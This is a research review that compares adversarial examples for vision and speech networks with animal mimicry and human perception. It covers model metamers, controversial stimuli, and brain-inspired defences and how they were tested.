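Natural selection works like a black-box attack because it has no access to a predator's brain. Hoverflies vary at random, and those that predators spare leave more offspring. Nguyen and colleagues evolved the first fooling images in much the same way. Without a gradient to show which changes would help, selection needs many generations, and each intermediate form has to survive well enough to reproduce.

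The total change can also be large, because no set limit keeps a hoverfly looking like its plainer ancestors, and the difference can be visible. The right answer is always clear, though, because a striped hoverfly is still a fly, whereas altering a photograph can make its correct label uncertain.

Predators can learn not to be fooled, as the great tits did in days. This resembles adversarial training, except that a bird has no reason to keep practising if there is other food about. Over generations, selection can also favour predators that make fewer mistakes, but a fooled predator usually loses only a meal, while a mimic that fails to fool one may be killed. Gilbert explains that birds that have eaten hoverflies sometimes attack wasps by mistake, which favours wasps that look different from the mimics. But selection acts more strongly on the mimics, so they catch up. Jewel beetles can evolve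 to ignore bottles without the bottles evolving in response.

### Whose eyes a mimic has to fool

A hoverfly's stripes help it only by deceiving animals that might eat it. If mantises were its only predators, a likeness of about 50% might protect it as well as a perfect one, and there would be little selection for a closer match, even if a great tit or a person might recognise the hoverfly immediately. A hoverfly hunted by several kinds of predator is more like an image designed to fool several networks at once, because its appearance has to fool all of them reasonably well.

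Hoverfly mimicry evolved to fool predators, which don't include people, so when a hoverfly fools a person, the deception has transferred to a new kind of observer. Pigeons' and people's rankings broadly agree, which is evidence that this happens often, though the two exceptions show that the transfer is incomplete. The agreement doesn't show that birds and people process the insects in the same way, because almost any visual system may pick up bold stripes easily.

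People's judgements are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a mimic works. Easley and Hassall, in *Field estimates of survival do not reflect ratings of mimetic similarity*, studied 77 hoverfly species and found that those rated more wasp-like did not survive correspondingly better in the wild. People may also judge mimics from the wrong angle. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, point out that people usually look at hoverflies from above, at rest or in photographs, while a predator may approach from the side or below.

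## Images and sounds on which robust networks and people disagree

Most attacks on networks exploit their sensitivity to small differences, which leads a network to give different labels to two pictures that people class together. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, but it can worsen the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which a network gives the same label to pictures that people classify differently. Similarly, a bird that avoids hoverflies as well as wasps responds in the same way to two insects that a person can tell apart.

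### Turning a 3 into a 5

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Suppose that shifting the same 3 slightly to one side changes 100 pixels. People see a new digit after the first change but not after the second. Now suppose that a classifier has to keep its answer whenever at most $k$ pixels change:

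| $k$ | The 5 made from the 3 | The shifted 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Can answer "5" | May get it wrong |
| 20 to 99 | Must answer "3" | May get it wrong |
| 100 or more | Must answer "3" | Must answer "3" |

No value of $k$ guarantees the right answer to both pictures, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how different two digits look to people. The L2 and L∞ norms have the same problem. A measure without this problem would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, because anyone who had it could give a new picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

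The researchers tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.4, meaning that each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit and made the original as much like it as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

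One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of the test digits, whatever change was made within this limit. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's pictures, but its answers matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones, because people often no longer thought the original label was right.

Adversarially trained networks had the same fault. On pictures where changes within a budget of 0.3 had made people see a different digit, an unprotected network gave people's new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained at that budget never did. Such a network can still do well on ordinary tests because the digits in MNIST are centred and tidied up. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and small perturbations can't change that number much. It is presumably of very little use for identifying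 digits in handwriting generally.

MNIST is a special case, because researchers can make digit classifiers robust to changes large enough to turn one digit into another. Robust ImageNet classifiers usually have an L∞ budget of 4 levels, which is far too small to turn a dog into a crab. But a network may also be insensitive to changes larger than its training budget. On MNIST, a network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than an unprotected one on changes of 0.3 or more.

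### Correct answers on unreadable pictures

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack by looking for a large change to the picture that leaves the network's answer the same:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \ge \epsilon} \; -\log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

The pictures came from CIFAR-10. As the change grew, they dissolved into coloured noise, but a standard ResNet-18 still gave every one its original label with almost complete confidence. Five people also tried to name the pictures, with "cannot tell" as one of the options:

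| L2 norm of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, designed change | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise of the same size | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| ResNet-18 correct, designed change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This was a very small pilot. People made only 12 judgements at the largest perturbation size, so the 8% is a single correct answer. They did about as badly with random noise, which isn't surprising, because an L2 norm of 16 on such a small picture allows a root-mean-square change of 74 levels. The unusual result is that ResNet-18 still named the pictures correctly. The attack preserved whatever ResNet-18 relied on, and much of that was peculiar to it, since a second network named only 48.5% of the same pictures correctly. The attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially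 trained network that was 45% accurate under ordinary attacks.

It is debatable whether the network made a mistake, because it gave the label of the original photograph, but its confidence is harder to defend. The altered pictures also produced different internal responses from ordinary photographs, and Borji could use these responses to detect all of the altered pictures, at least until the attack took the detector into account. A stricter test of invariance uses pictures that match a photograph in both the network's internal responses and its answer.

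### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour because they have the same effect on the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces the same internal response in a model as a natural input does.

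To make one, they chose a photograph and one stage of a network, and recorded the responses $A$ of all the units at that stage. They then started from random noise, which produced different responses $A'$, and used gradients to change the pixels so as to reduce the mismatch

$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

They repeated this step 24,000 times. Signals in these networks run only forwards, so once one stage matches, all the later stages match too, and the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. The match is never exact, so the researchers kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph much more closely than two unrelated photographs match each other and received the same label.

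The toy cats and dogs show why people may not recognise a metamer. Suppose a standard network's response is shape + 20 × texture. An ordinary cat, with shape +1 and texture +0.1, gives a response of 3. A picture with shape −1 and texture +0.2 also gives 3, so it is a metamer of the cat, but a person who judges by shape will call it a dog. If adversarial training makes the network respond only to shape, every metamer of the cat must have shape +1, so the person will call each one a cat whatever its texture.

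Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They named nearly 90% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with about 6% expected from random guessing.

For ten standard networks, people recognised fewer metamers when the researchers matched later stages. With the last stages, people were close to guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave much the same result. So did networks trained to rely less on texture, so the preference for texture that Wichmann and Geirhos emphasise can't be the whole explanation.

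People recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of networks with standard training. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit. But metamers from the late stages of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with how often people recognised the metamers (correlation 0.31).

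A network that fails this test does not discard the same information as human vision, at least for naming objects. Passing is much weaker evidence that the two match. As Feather and colleagues point out, a model that only copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the photographs.

### One network's metamers in other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. The other networks generally misclassified late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, as people did, but did better on metamers of robust networks. Across 219 stages of vision networks, the average accuracy of the other networks closely tracked people's accuracy on the same metamers.

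A metamer keeps the features its own network responds to and leaves everything else to chance. People and other networks can name the object if those features are useful to almost any system that recognises objects, but not if they are quirks of that one network. So when a network disagrees with people, it often disagrees with other networks too. Researchers can therefore use other networks to screen for unrecognisable metamers before recruiting people.

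Each person's vision might have quirks, but nobody can test this by making metamers for an individual brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are inevitable, because adversarial training reduced them in networks. This result shows that a recognition system can have fewer quirks, but it doesn't show that people have few.

### Metamers and distorted commands in hearing

Feather and colleagues repeated the experiments with two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Both networks first convert the sound into a cochleagram, which imitates how the inner ear separates frequencies. Listeners, choosing from 793 words, again recognised fewer metamers from later stages, many of which sounded like noise. Adversarial training again made metamers easier to recognise in most cases, and it helped more when it perturbed the cochleagram rather than the raw sound.

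Listeners who can't identify a word out of 793 options might still partly understand it. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied this problem with adversarial speech. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had earlier distorted spoken commands by removing the parts of the sound that one speech-recognition program didn't use. The program could still transcribe the commands, but no listener could, and the researchers concluded that people did not hear the clips as speech.

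Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same method and asked easier questions, each with two possible answers. They recruited 100 people for each experiment, and about three-quarters passed the attention and sound checks.

| Question | Correct answers (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Which is speech, this clip or the same clip played backwards? | 70.6% |
| Is this clip speech? | 62.2% |
| Which word completes this familiar phrase? | 67.6% |
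| The same question, with the answers hidden until the clip ended | 67.8% |
| What is the answer to this sum? | 64.6% |

The sums are the most demanding test because a listener who mishears one word will usually get the wrong answer. Someone who caught only "minus" could still improve their odds by choosing the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the sums for which that strategy fails. People still got 67.8% of those right. If people either understood a sum completely or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they understood about 29% of the sums.

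So the clips were much easier to understand than the transcription test suggested, though still hard. The two experiments with phrases probably overstate how easy the clips were, because they used the 20 phrases that people had been best at telling from non-speech. The clips also began as real speech, so people may have heard parts of it that remained after the distortion.

This weakens the evidence from speech metamers more than that from picture metamers. In the picture test, people already had to choose one of 16 categories, and their wrong answers for late stages showed no reliable pattern. If they had half-recognised the objects, they would probably have confused some categories consistently, such as cats and dogs.

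### Sounds that separate two models of the auditory cortex

Brain scans can also show how well a network matches human hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard speech network with a robust version. They fitted both to fMRI scans of 30 people listening to everyday sounds. The two networks predicted the responses to new everyday sounds about equally well, and their predictions were so similar that no scan of people listening to such sounds could have shown which was better.

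The researchers therefore designed sounds for which the predictions would differ. Write $S_i$ and $R_i$ for the responses that the standard and robust networks predict at location $i$ in the auditory cortex, and $V_i$ for a target set at five times the usual variance. They adjusted the sounds to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big( \operatorname{cov}(S_i, R_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\operatorname{var} S_i - V_i)^2 + (\operatorname{var} R_i - V_i)^2\big] \Big)$$

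The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The other terms keep the predicted responses varied enough to detect in a noisy scan. Some of the resulting sounds resembled speech, and others were clusters of tones or bursts of noise.

Six new listeners then heard both kinds of sound in the scanner. The robust network's predictions were slightly more accurate on the designed sounds than on everyday ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. The formula treats the two networks alike, so it did not favour the robust one. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) report in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* that the robust network's predictions were substantially better in every region they tested. Prince and colleagues found much the same in the IT cortex of macaques.

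### Controversial stimuli

These sounds apply an idea from object recognition to brain responses. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) developed that idea. A controversial stimulus is an input optimised to make two models give confident, conflicting answers. If two networks both classify ordinary photographs correctly, those photographs can't show which network is more like a person. But if one network labels a picture "lion" and the other "race car", a person's answer must count against at least one of them.

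The method also avoids the dispute over whether an altered picture of a dog has become a picture of a crab, because the experimenters only compare the networks' answers with people's.

Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a standard network and a robust one classified a picture differently, people tended to agree with the robust one, according to Reznik and colleagues. When two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture. Like fooling images, these unrecognisable pictures are a less direct test of where people and networks place the boundary between two classes of object.

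### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of objects. They searched for inputs $u$ to the generator $G$ that would make one classifier choose class $a$ and another choose class $b$:

$$\max_u \; \log p_1\big(a \mid G(u)\big) + \log p_2\big(b \mid G(u)\big)$$

In each of up to 500 rounds, the search tried 22 sets of inputs and used the results, rather than gradients, to choose the next 22.

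The study used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two attention-based (ViT-B and Swin-L), all adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4 levels. The eight classes were a bird, a frog, a dog, a lion, a container ship, a garbage truck, a race car and a military plane. The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair. Reznik and colleagues kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination, or 1,008 pictures in total (6 × 56 × 3). All the pictures contained object-like shapes, though some were hard to describe.

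Sixty people each saw 168 pictures, so ten people judged each picture. For each one, they chose between the two labels the networks disagreed about and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the networks disagreed about these labels, and they could take as long as they liked.

| Basis of the prediction | How often it matched a person's answer |
|---|---|
| One of the four networks, on pictures designed on it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
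| The same, where all ten people agreed | 45.3% to 54.5% |
| The same, where the person was certain | 48.0% to 52.6% |
| One of the four networks, on pictures designed on the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the pictures | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The last row gives the human agreement ceiling for the pictures in the first row, and it shows that people weren't just guessing. For a person's most confident answers, the ceiling rose to about 93%, while the networks used to design the pictures stayed at 50%.

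A more sensitive measure also accounted for how confident the person and the network were. On a scale from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both reliably above zero. The two attention-based networks did not score reliably above zero. All four scored far below the human ceiling, which was over 0.7 for the full set of pictures.

### Whether the method forces the result

Under this method, the four networks' scores must average 50%, though each network can score higher or lower. The two networks in a pair give opposite answers to every picture, so a person's answer always matches exactly one of them. If one network matches people 60% of the time, the other must match them 40% of the time. The four reported scores, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, do average 50%.

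Although the networks' average score must be 50%, a single network can score well above that, as Reznik and colleagues showed with simulated participants. They used one network's predictions as the simulated people's preferences and added enough randomness to match the disagreement among the real participants. They did this for each of the four networks in turn, and the chosen network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the pictures designed using it. The other three would then average about 38%. In the real experiment, no network stood out like this, and people's answers didn't significantly favour either network in any of the six pairs.

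The simulation shows that a network that classified these pictures as people do could have scored well. But the 50% score does not measure how badly robust networks match people in general. Two networks could agree with people on almost every photograph, disagree with each other on the rest, and each match people on half of those. A search for pictures on which the networks disagree would find only those cases.

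### Seventeen networks that the search had not used

The 17 additional networks give a fairer estimate, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to design or choose any of the pictures. On average, these networks matched a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did (95% interval, 12 to 16 points). So the mismatch isn't caused only by attacking a particular network, although pictures that divide two robust networks may well be difficult for other networks too.

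The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Like the results for metamers, this suggests that many of their errors are peculiar to each network. A rough calculation shows how many they might share. Suppose that every picture has one answer that people tend to give, and that a person gives it with probability $a$ and a network with probability $b$, independently of one another. A person and a network then agree with probability

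$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

From the observed agreement rates, $a$ is about 90% and $b$ is about 72%. Two networks with unrelated errors would then agree about 60% of the time. The networks actually agreed 67.2% of the time, so they may share some errors, or some pictures may be harder for all of them.

Reznik and colleagues did not find that more robust networks were more like people. They compared two measures of agreement with people against each network's accuracy on attacked pictures, its accuracy on ordinary pictures and its size. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation would need to be close to 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest link. But Feather and colleagues also found no reliable link in a different test.

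Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs. The generated pictures lie farther away, where nothing in the training objective makes the network's boundary between lions and race cars match people's. Perturbations designed on robust networks can still change people's answers, because this requires only a partial match between network and person. A search for controversial stimuli finds pictures where the two don't match.

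All 21 networks in the study came from work on robustness to one kind of change, L∞ perturbations of 4 levels on ImageNet. Networks trained to resist other kinds might match people better or worse.

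## Whether networks made more brain-like are harder to fool

If people and monkeys resist most of the perturbations that fool standard networks, a network that works more like a brain should resist them too. Some researchers have tested this by building part of a brain's behaviour into a network and then attacking it. Others have scored existing networks on how closely they resemble brains or people and checked whether those with higher scores are harder to fool.

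Single sites in a macaque's IT cortex proved about as sensitive as units in robust networks, which weakens the premise that brains are harder to fool than networks. A network that matched those sites would still be much more robust than a standard one. But a network can also seem more robust for reasons unrelated to brains, such as blur, added noise or a weak attack.

### Training on the responses of mice and monkeys

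Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, worked with mice because genetic tools let them record from about 8,000 neurons at once. Awake mice saw thousands of greyscale photographs for half a second each. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how similarly the primary visual cortex responded, on a scale from −1 to 1. Single responses are very noisy, so they used similarities from a model fitted to the recordings.

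They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures and to reproduce the mouse's similarities at the same time. With $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of two photographs, the training minimised

$$L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \big(\operatorname{artanh} S_{ij}^{\text{network}} - \operatorname{artanh} S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\big)^2$$

averaged over pairs. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the mouse data count. Two photographs that produce similar activity in the mouse should therefore produce similar activity in the network.

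To measure robustness, they searched for the smallest untargeted perturbation that fooled the network on each of 1,000 pictures, and took the median.

| What the network had to match during training | Median L∞ change that fooled it, in levels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 |
| Similarities from another network | 0.71 |
| The mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.77 |
| The mouse similarities | 0.87 |

The mouse data helped, but shuffled data produced more than half of the gain. The correct similarities added only about a tenth of a level. Li and colleagues give a figure of 0.029, or 7.4 levels, for adversarial training. They point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation it uses, whereas their network also improved under the L2 norm, from 0.09 to 0.13. Under L∞, however, the figure for adversarial training is still more than eight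 times their network's.

In 2021, Safarani and colleagues trained a VGG19 to predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex while it learned to classify pictures. It coped better with ordinary corruptions such as noise. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, later ran strong targeted attacks on networks trained with each animal's data. Half of the attacks succeeded at these L∞ budgets:

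| Network | Without brain data | With brain data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 1.25 levels | 2.89 levels |
| VGG19, monkey data | 1.84 levels | 2.46 levels |

The mouse data appear to help more here than in 2019, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a targeted attack generally needs a larger change than an untargeted one. This test also compared each network only with an ordinary one, without a shuffled control, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the animal data.

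In 2022, Joel Dapello and colleagues trained networks to match responses in macaque IT cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway. The networks became more robust and behaved more like people, according to Qian, Geisler and Wei's *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2026). The title of *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) suggests that electrical recordings from the human scalp (EEG) have been less useful.

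### Blur without brain data

Mice have poor eyesight. Given the size at which each animal saw the pictures, neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex respond best to patterns that repeat about 2.7 times across a picture, compared with about 16 times for a monkey's. This number of repeats is the pattern's spatial frequency, which is higher for fine detail than for coarse outlines. In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues suspected that the network had mainly learned from the mouse data to rely less on fine detail.

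They tested this with hybrid pictures that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. As the first photograph supplied more of the frequencies, each network eventually switched to naming it. The mouse-trained network switched when the first photograph supplied frequencies up to 37% of the maximum, while the ordinary one switched at 53%. The monkey data had a smaller effect, lowering the switching point from 43% to 38%.

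If a preference for coarse structure is what makes a network robust, it should be possible to produce the robustness without any animals. The researchers put a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary ResNet-18. For a blur of width $\sigma$ pixels, a ripple with $f$ cycles per pixel keeps a fraction

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

of its strength. With their width of 1.5 pixels, a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels keeps about 6% and one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 90%. An attacker can calculate gradients through the blur, but has to use coarser changes, which the network resists better.

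Li and colleagues report that the blurred network was about as robust as the other robust networks they examined, some of which were adversarially trained. All of those networks also relied more on coarse structure than standard ones. The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet, and too much blur reduced accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions. The monkey-trained network became more robust with little change in its preferred frequencies, so blur probably doesn't fully explain the robustness.

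### Guidance from human brain scans

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the blur explanation on ResNet-18 networks that sorted photographs into 50 ImageNet categories and were trained to match human fMRI scans. Seven networks each learned to match one region of the visual pathway, and those matched to later regions were more robust. Networks trained with random signals or with scans paired with the wrong pictures did not show the same gains, so this is better evidence than the mouse experiment that brain data improves robustness.

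Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on by attacking it and measuring how much of the perturbation fell in each frequency band. Among the seven guided networks and three controls, the more robust networks relied more on very low frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less on the highest ones (−0.81). Robustness correlated most strongly (0.98) with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per picture, which earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition.

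New networks trained to rely on the middle band were less robust than ordinary ones, even though a correlation of 0.98 would normally make that band a very promising explanation. A stronger bias toward the band made them worse. Training networks to rely on low frequencies helped slightly at best, although it shifted their frequency bias much further than the brain scans had. Training them to rely on both bands also reduced robustness.

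They produced these biases by scrambling the unwanted frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. This kept the strength of each ripple but changed its position, so those frequencies no longer formed recognisable edges and shapes. The new networks shifted towards the intended bands, but their internal responses became little or no more like those in the human brain.

Later stages of the visual pathway differ from earlier ones in many ways, so a property that increases along the pathway with robustness may not cause it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain scans instead help a network group pictures of the same category more tightly and separate the categories more cleanly. Earlier work found a similar benefit from copying only the coarse structure of the brain's responses, but nobody yet knows which part of that structure matters.

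The results don't really contradict the success of the blurring layer, because a blur in front of a network weakens the perturbation in every picture the network sees. Scrambled training pictures only change what the network learns, so fine perturbations still reach it at full strength. Shao and colleagues also warn that a fixed layer can alter the gradients that both training and attacks use, which makes its benefits harder to interpret. So blur can protect a network, but it probably isn't the main reason that human brain data protect one.

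### A simulated visual cortex with noise

A network can also copy the brain's design without being trained on recordings. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first observed that convolutional networks with a layer more like the macaque's primary visual cortex were harder to fool. They then built networks called VOneNets by replacing the first stage of several existing networks with a fixed simulation of that area. The simulation contained filters for edges at different angles and sizes, two types of model cell, and random noise like the variation in real neurons' firing.

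VOneNets beat the original networks by 18% and the best competing methods by 3% on a combined test of white-box attacks and ordinary corruptions. The 3% lead doesn't mean that VOneNets resist attacks better than adversarially trained networks, because better results on corruptions could offset worse results on attacks in the combined score.

The noise causes a more serious difficulty. If a network's responses vary randomly, so does its gradient, and an attacker who calculates it once may step in a poor direction. The network then looks robust because the attack is weak. A better attack averages over $m$ runs with different noise $\xi_k$:

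$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x \big[-\log p(y \mid x+\delta, \xi_k)\big]$$

The random part of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so 100 runs reduce it tenfold. Li and colleagues (2023) left networks with random noise out of their comparison because such networks had often seemed robust until they were properly attacked.

Dapello and colleagues found that much of the VOneNets' robustness came from noise, though noise alone couldn't explain it. Much of the robustness remained when they switched the noise off during the attack, which suggests that training with noise had led the later layers to use more stable features. This does not show that the simulated cortex is essential, since noise during training can help other networks too.

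A later attempt to test VOneNets with a stronger attack was inconclusive because the attack would not run. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes one that needs no gradients, on seven VOneNets. They attributed the failure to altered or hidden gradients and suggested that earlier results may have overstated the networks' robustness.

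### A filter based on the retina

In the retina, channels called gap junctions let electric current flow directly between neighbouring light receptors, which smooths out noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of receptors, one per pixel, and fed its output to ordinary convolutional networks. The voltage $V_i$ of each receptor follows

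$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_{\text{leak}}(V_i - E) + g_{\text{gap}}\sum_{j}(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

where $I_i$ is the current produced by light, $E$ is a resting level and the sum covers up to four neighbours. The middle term pulls neighbouring voltages together, so the filter is another kind of blur. In a fine checkerboard, each receptor's voltage differs from that of all four neighbours by twice its own departure from the average. If the light changes slowly, the checkerboard comes through at a fraction

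$$\frac{g_{\text{leak}}}{g_{\text{leak}} + 8g_{\text{gap}}}$$

of the strength of a uniform change in light. With the simulation's values of 1.4 and 5 nanosiemens, that is about 3%.

On grey CIFAR-10 pictures, the filtered networks seemed very robust, especially when the researchers added random black and white pixels to the training pictures:

| Network behind the filter | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 30-step attack | One-step, after training with noise | 30-step, after training with noise |
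|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57% | 48% | 76% | 83% |
| VGG19 | 71% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Inception-V3 | 56% | 44% | 79% | 85% |

Other simple filters, such as JPEG compression, left accuracy at about 20% under the one-step attack and 10% under the 30-step attack. After training with noise, the filtered networks seemed to outperform adversarially trained ones.

However, two of the networks trained with noise did better under the 30-step attack than under the one-step attack, even though the 30-step attack had twice the budget. When a stronger attack does less damage, the test may be flawed. This happened because Yue and colleagues designed the perturbations without the filter, which was the main defence, and applied the filter afterwards. That made the attack closer to a transfer attack than a white-box one.

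They later rewrote the filter as a recurrent network, in which each receptor's output feeds back to that receptor and its neighbours over 600 time steps. This let them calculate gradients through the filter. Attacks that used these gradients eliminated the filter's benefit.

Yue and colleagues argue that the weakness may not matter in living animals, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need that feedback, because they could use a sufficiently good computer model of the retina to calculate which pictures get past it. The experiment shows that a retina-like filter can block perturbations designed for a network without one, but it gives no reason to think that gap junctions protect people from attacks designed to get past the retina.

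### Likeness scores and robustness

If brain-like processing generally made networks robust, the networks that score as most brain-like would be the hardest to fool. Hoak and colleagues tested this on 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that compares networks with primate brains and behaviour. They used its 106 benchmarks, which cover neural recordings, human behaviour and engineering tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They attacked the networks using AutoAttack with L∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 level. At these small budgets, the networks still gave enough correct answers for their robustness to be compared.

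| Average score on | Largest share of the variation in robustness it explained | Equivalent correlation, ignoring its sign | Budgets with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recordings | 13% | 0.36 | All three |
| Human behaviour | 7.1% | 0.27 | 0.25 level |
| Engineering tasks | 27% | 0.52 | 0.25 and 0.5 level |

Average likeness to the brain is therefore a weak guide to robustness. Many of the individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. The best predictors were benchmarks of texture and shape, including responses to textures in early visual areas and how often a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. With 106 benchmarks and three budgets, some strong correlations could arise by chance, but several related benchmarks gave the same result.

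Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that likeness to the brain causes robustness, because making a network robust can also make it more brain-like in one respect. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that robust networks' preferred spatial frequencies are closer to those of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex.

Qian and colleagues used a measure that focuses on the information needed to classify objects. For two categories, such as cars and planes, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two. This gave every picture a number, called a decision variable, for how strongly the neurons favoured "car". They did the same for each network and correlated the numbers across pictures within a category. Noise in the recordings lowers such correlations, so they divided by how well each system agreed with itself:

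$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{r_{\text{between systems}}}{r_{\text{within systems}}}$$

The second number comes from splitting each system's neurons or units into two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.8 within each system and at 0.4 between systems, the corrected value is 0.5.

The recordings came from areas V4 and IT of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

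| Comparison | Average decision-variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so by this trend the robust networks should have matched the monkeys better, but they matched slightly worse. They had become much more like one another but no more like the monkeys, which fits the finding that robust networks still disagree with people about many odd pictures. The recordings came from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons in each.

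Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared networks' mistakes with people's on photographs distorted in 65 ways, including blur, noise and low contrast. One of their two measures was error consistency, which is how often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

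Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The other measure was how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

The ranking of networks depended on how hard the pictures were for people. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than attention-based ones on moderately difficult pictures, but attention-based networks made the more human-like mistakes on very difficult ones. Networks trained on pictures and text together did well on both. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. A single likeness score can therefore depend heavily on which distortions the experimenters chose. Qian and colleagues add that error consistency falls when two observers differ in accuracy, even if they judge pictures in similar ways.

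*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring, which removes fine detail, makes networks' behaviour more like people's. Blurring can also make a network harder to fool, so a network could improve on both measures without becoming more like human vision in any other way.

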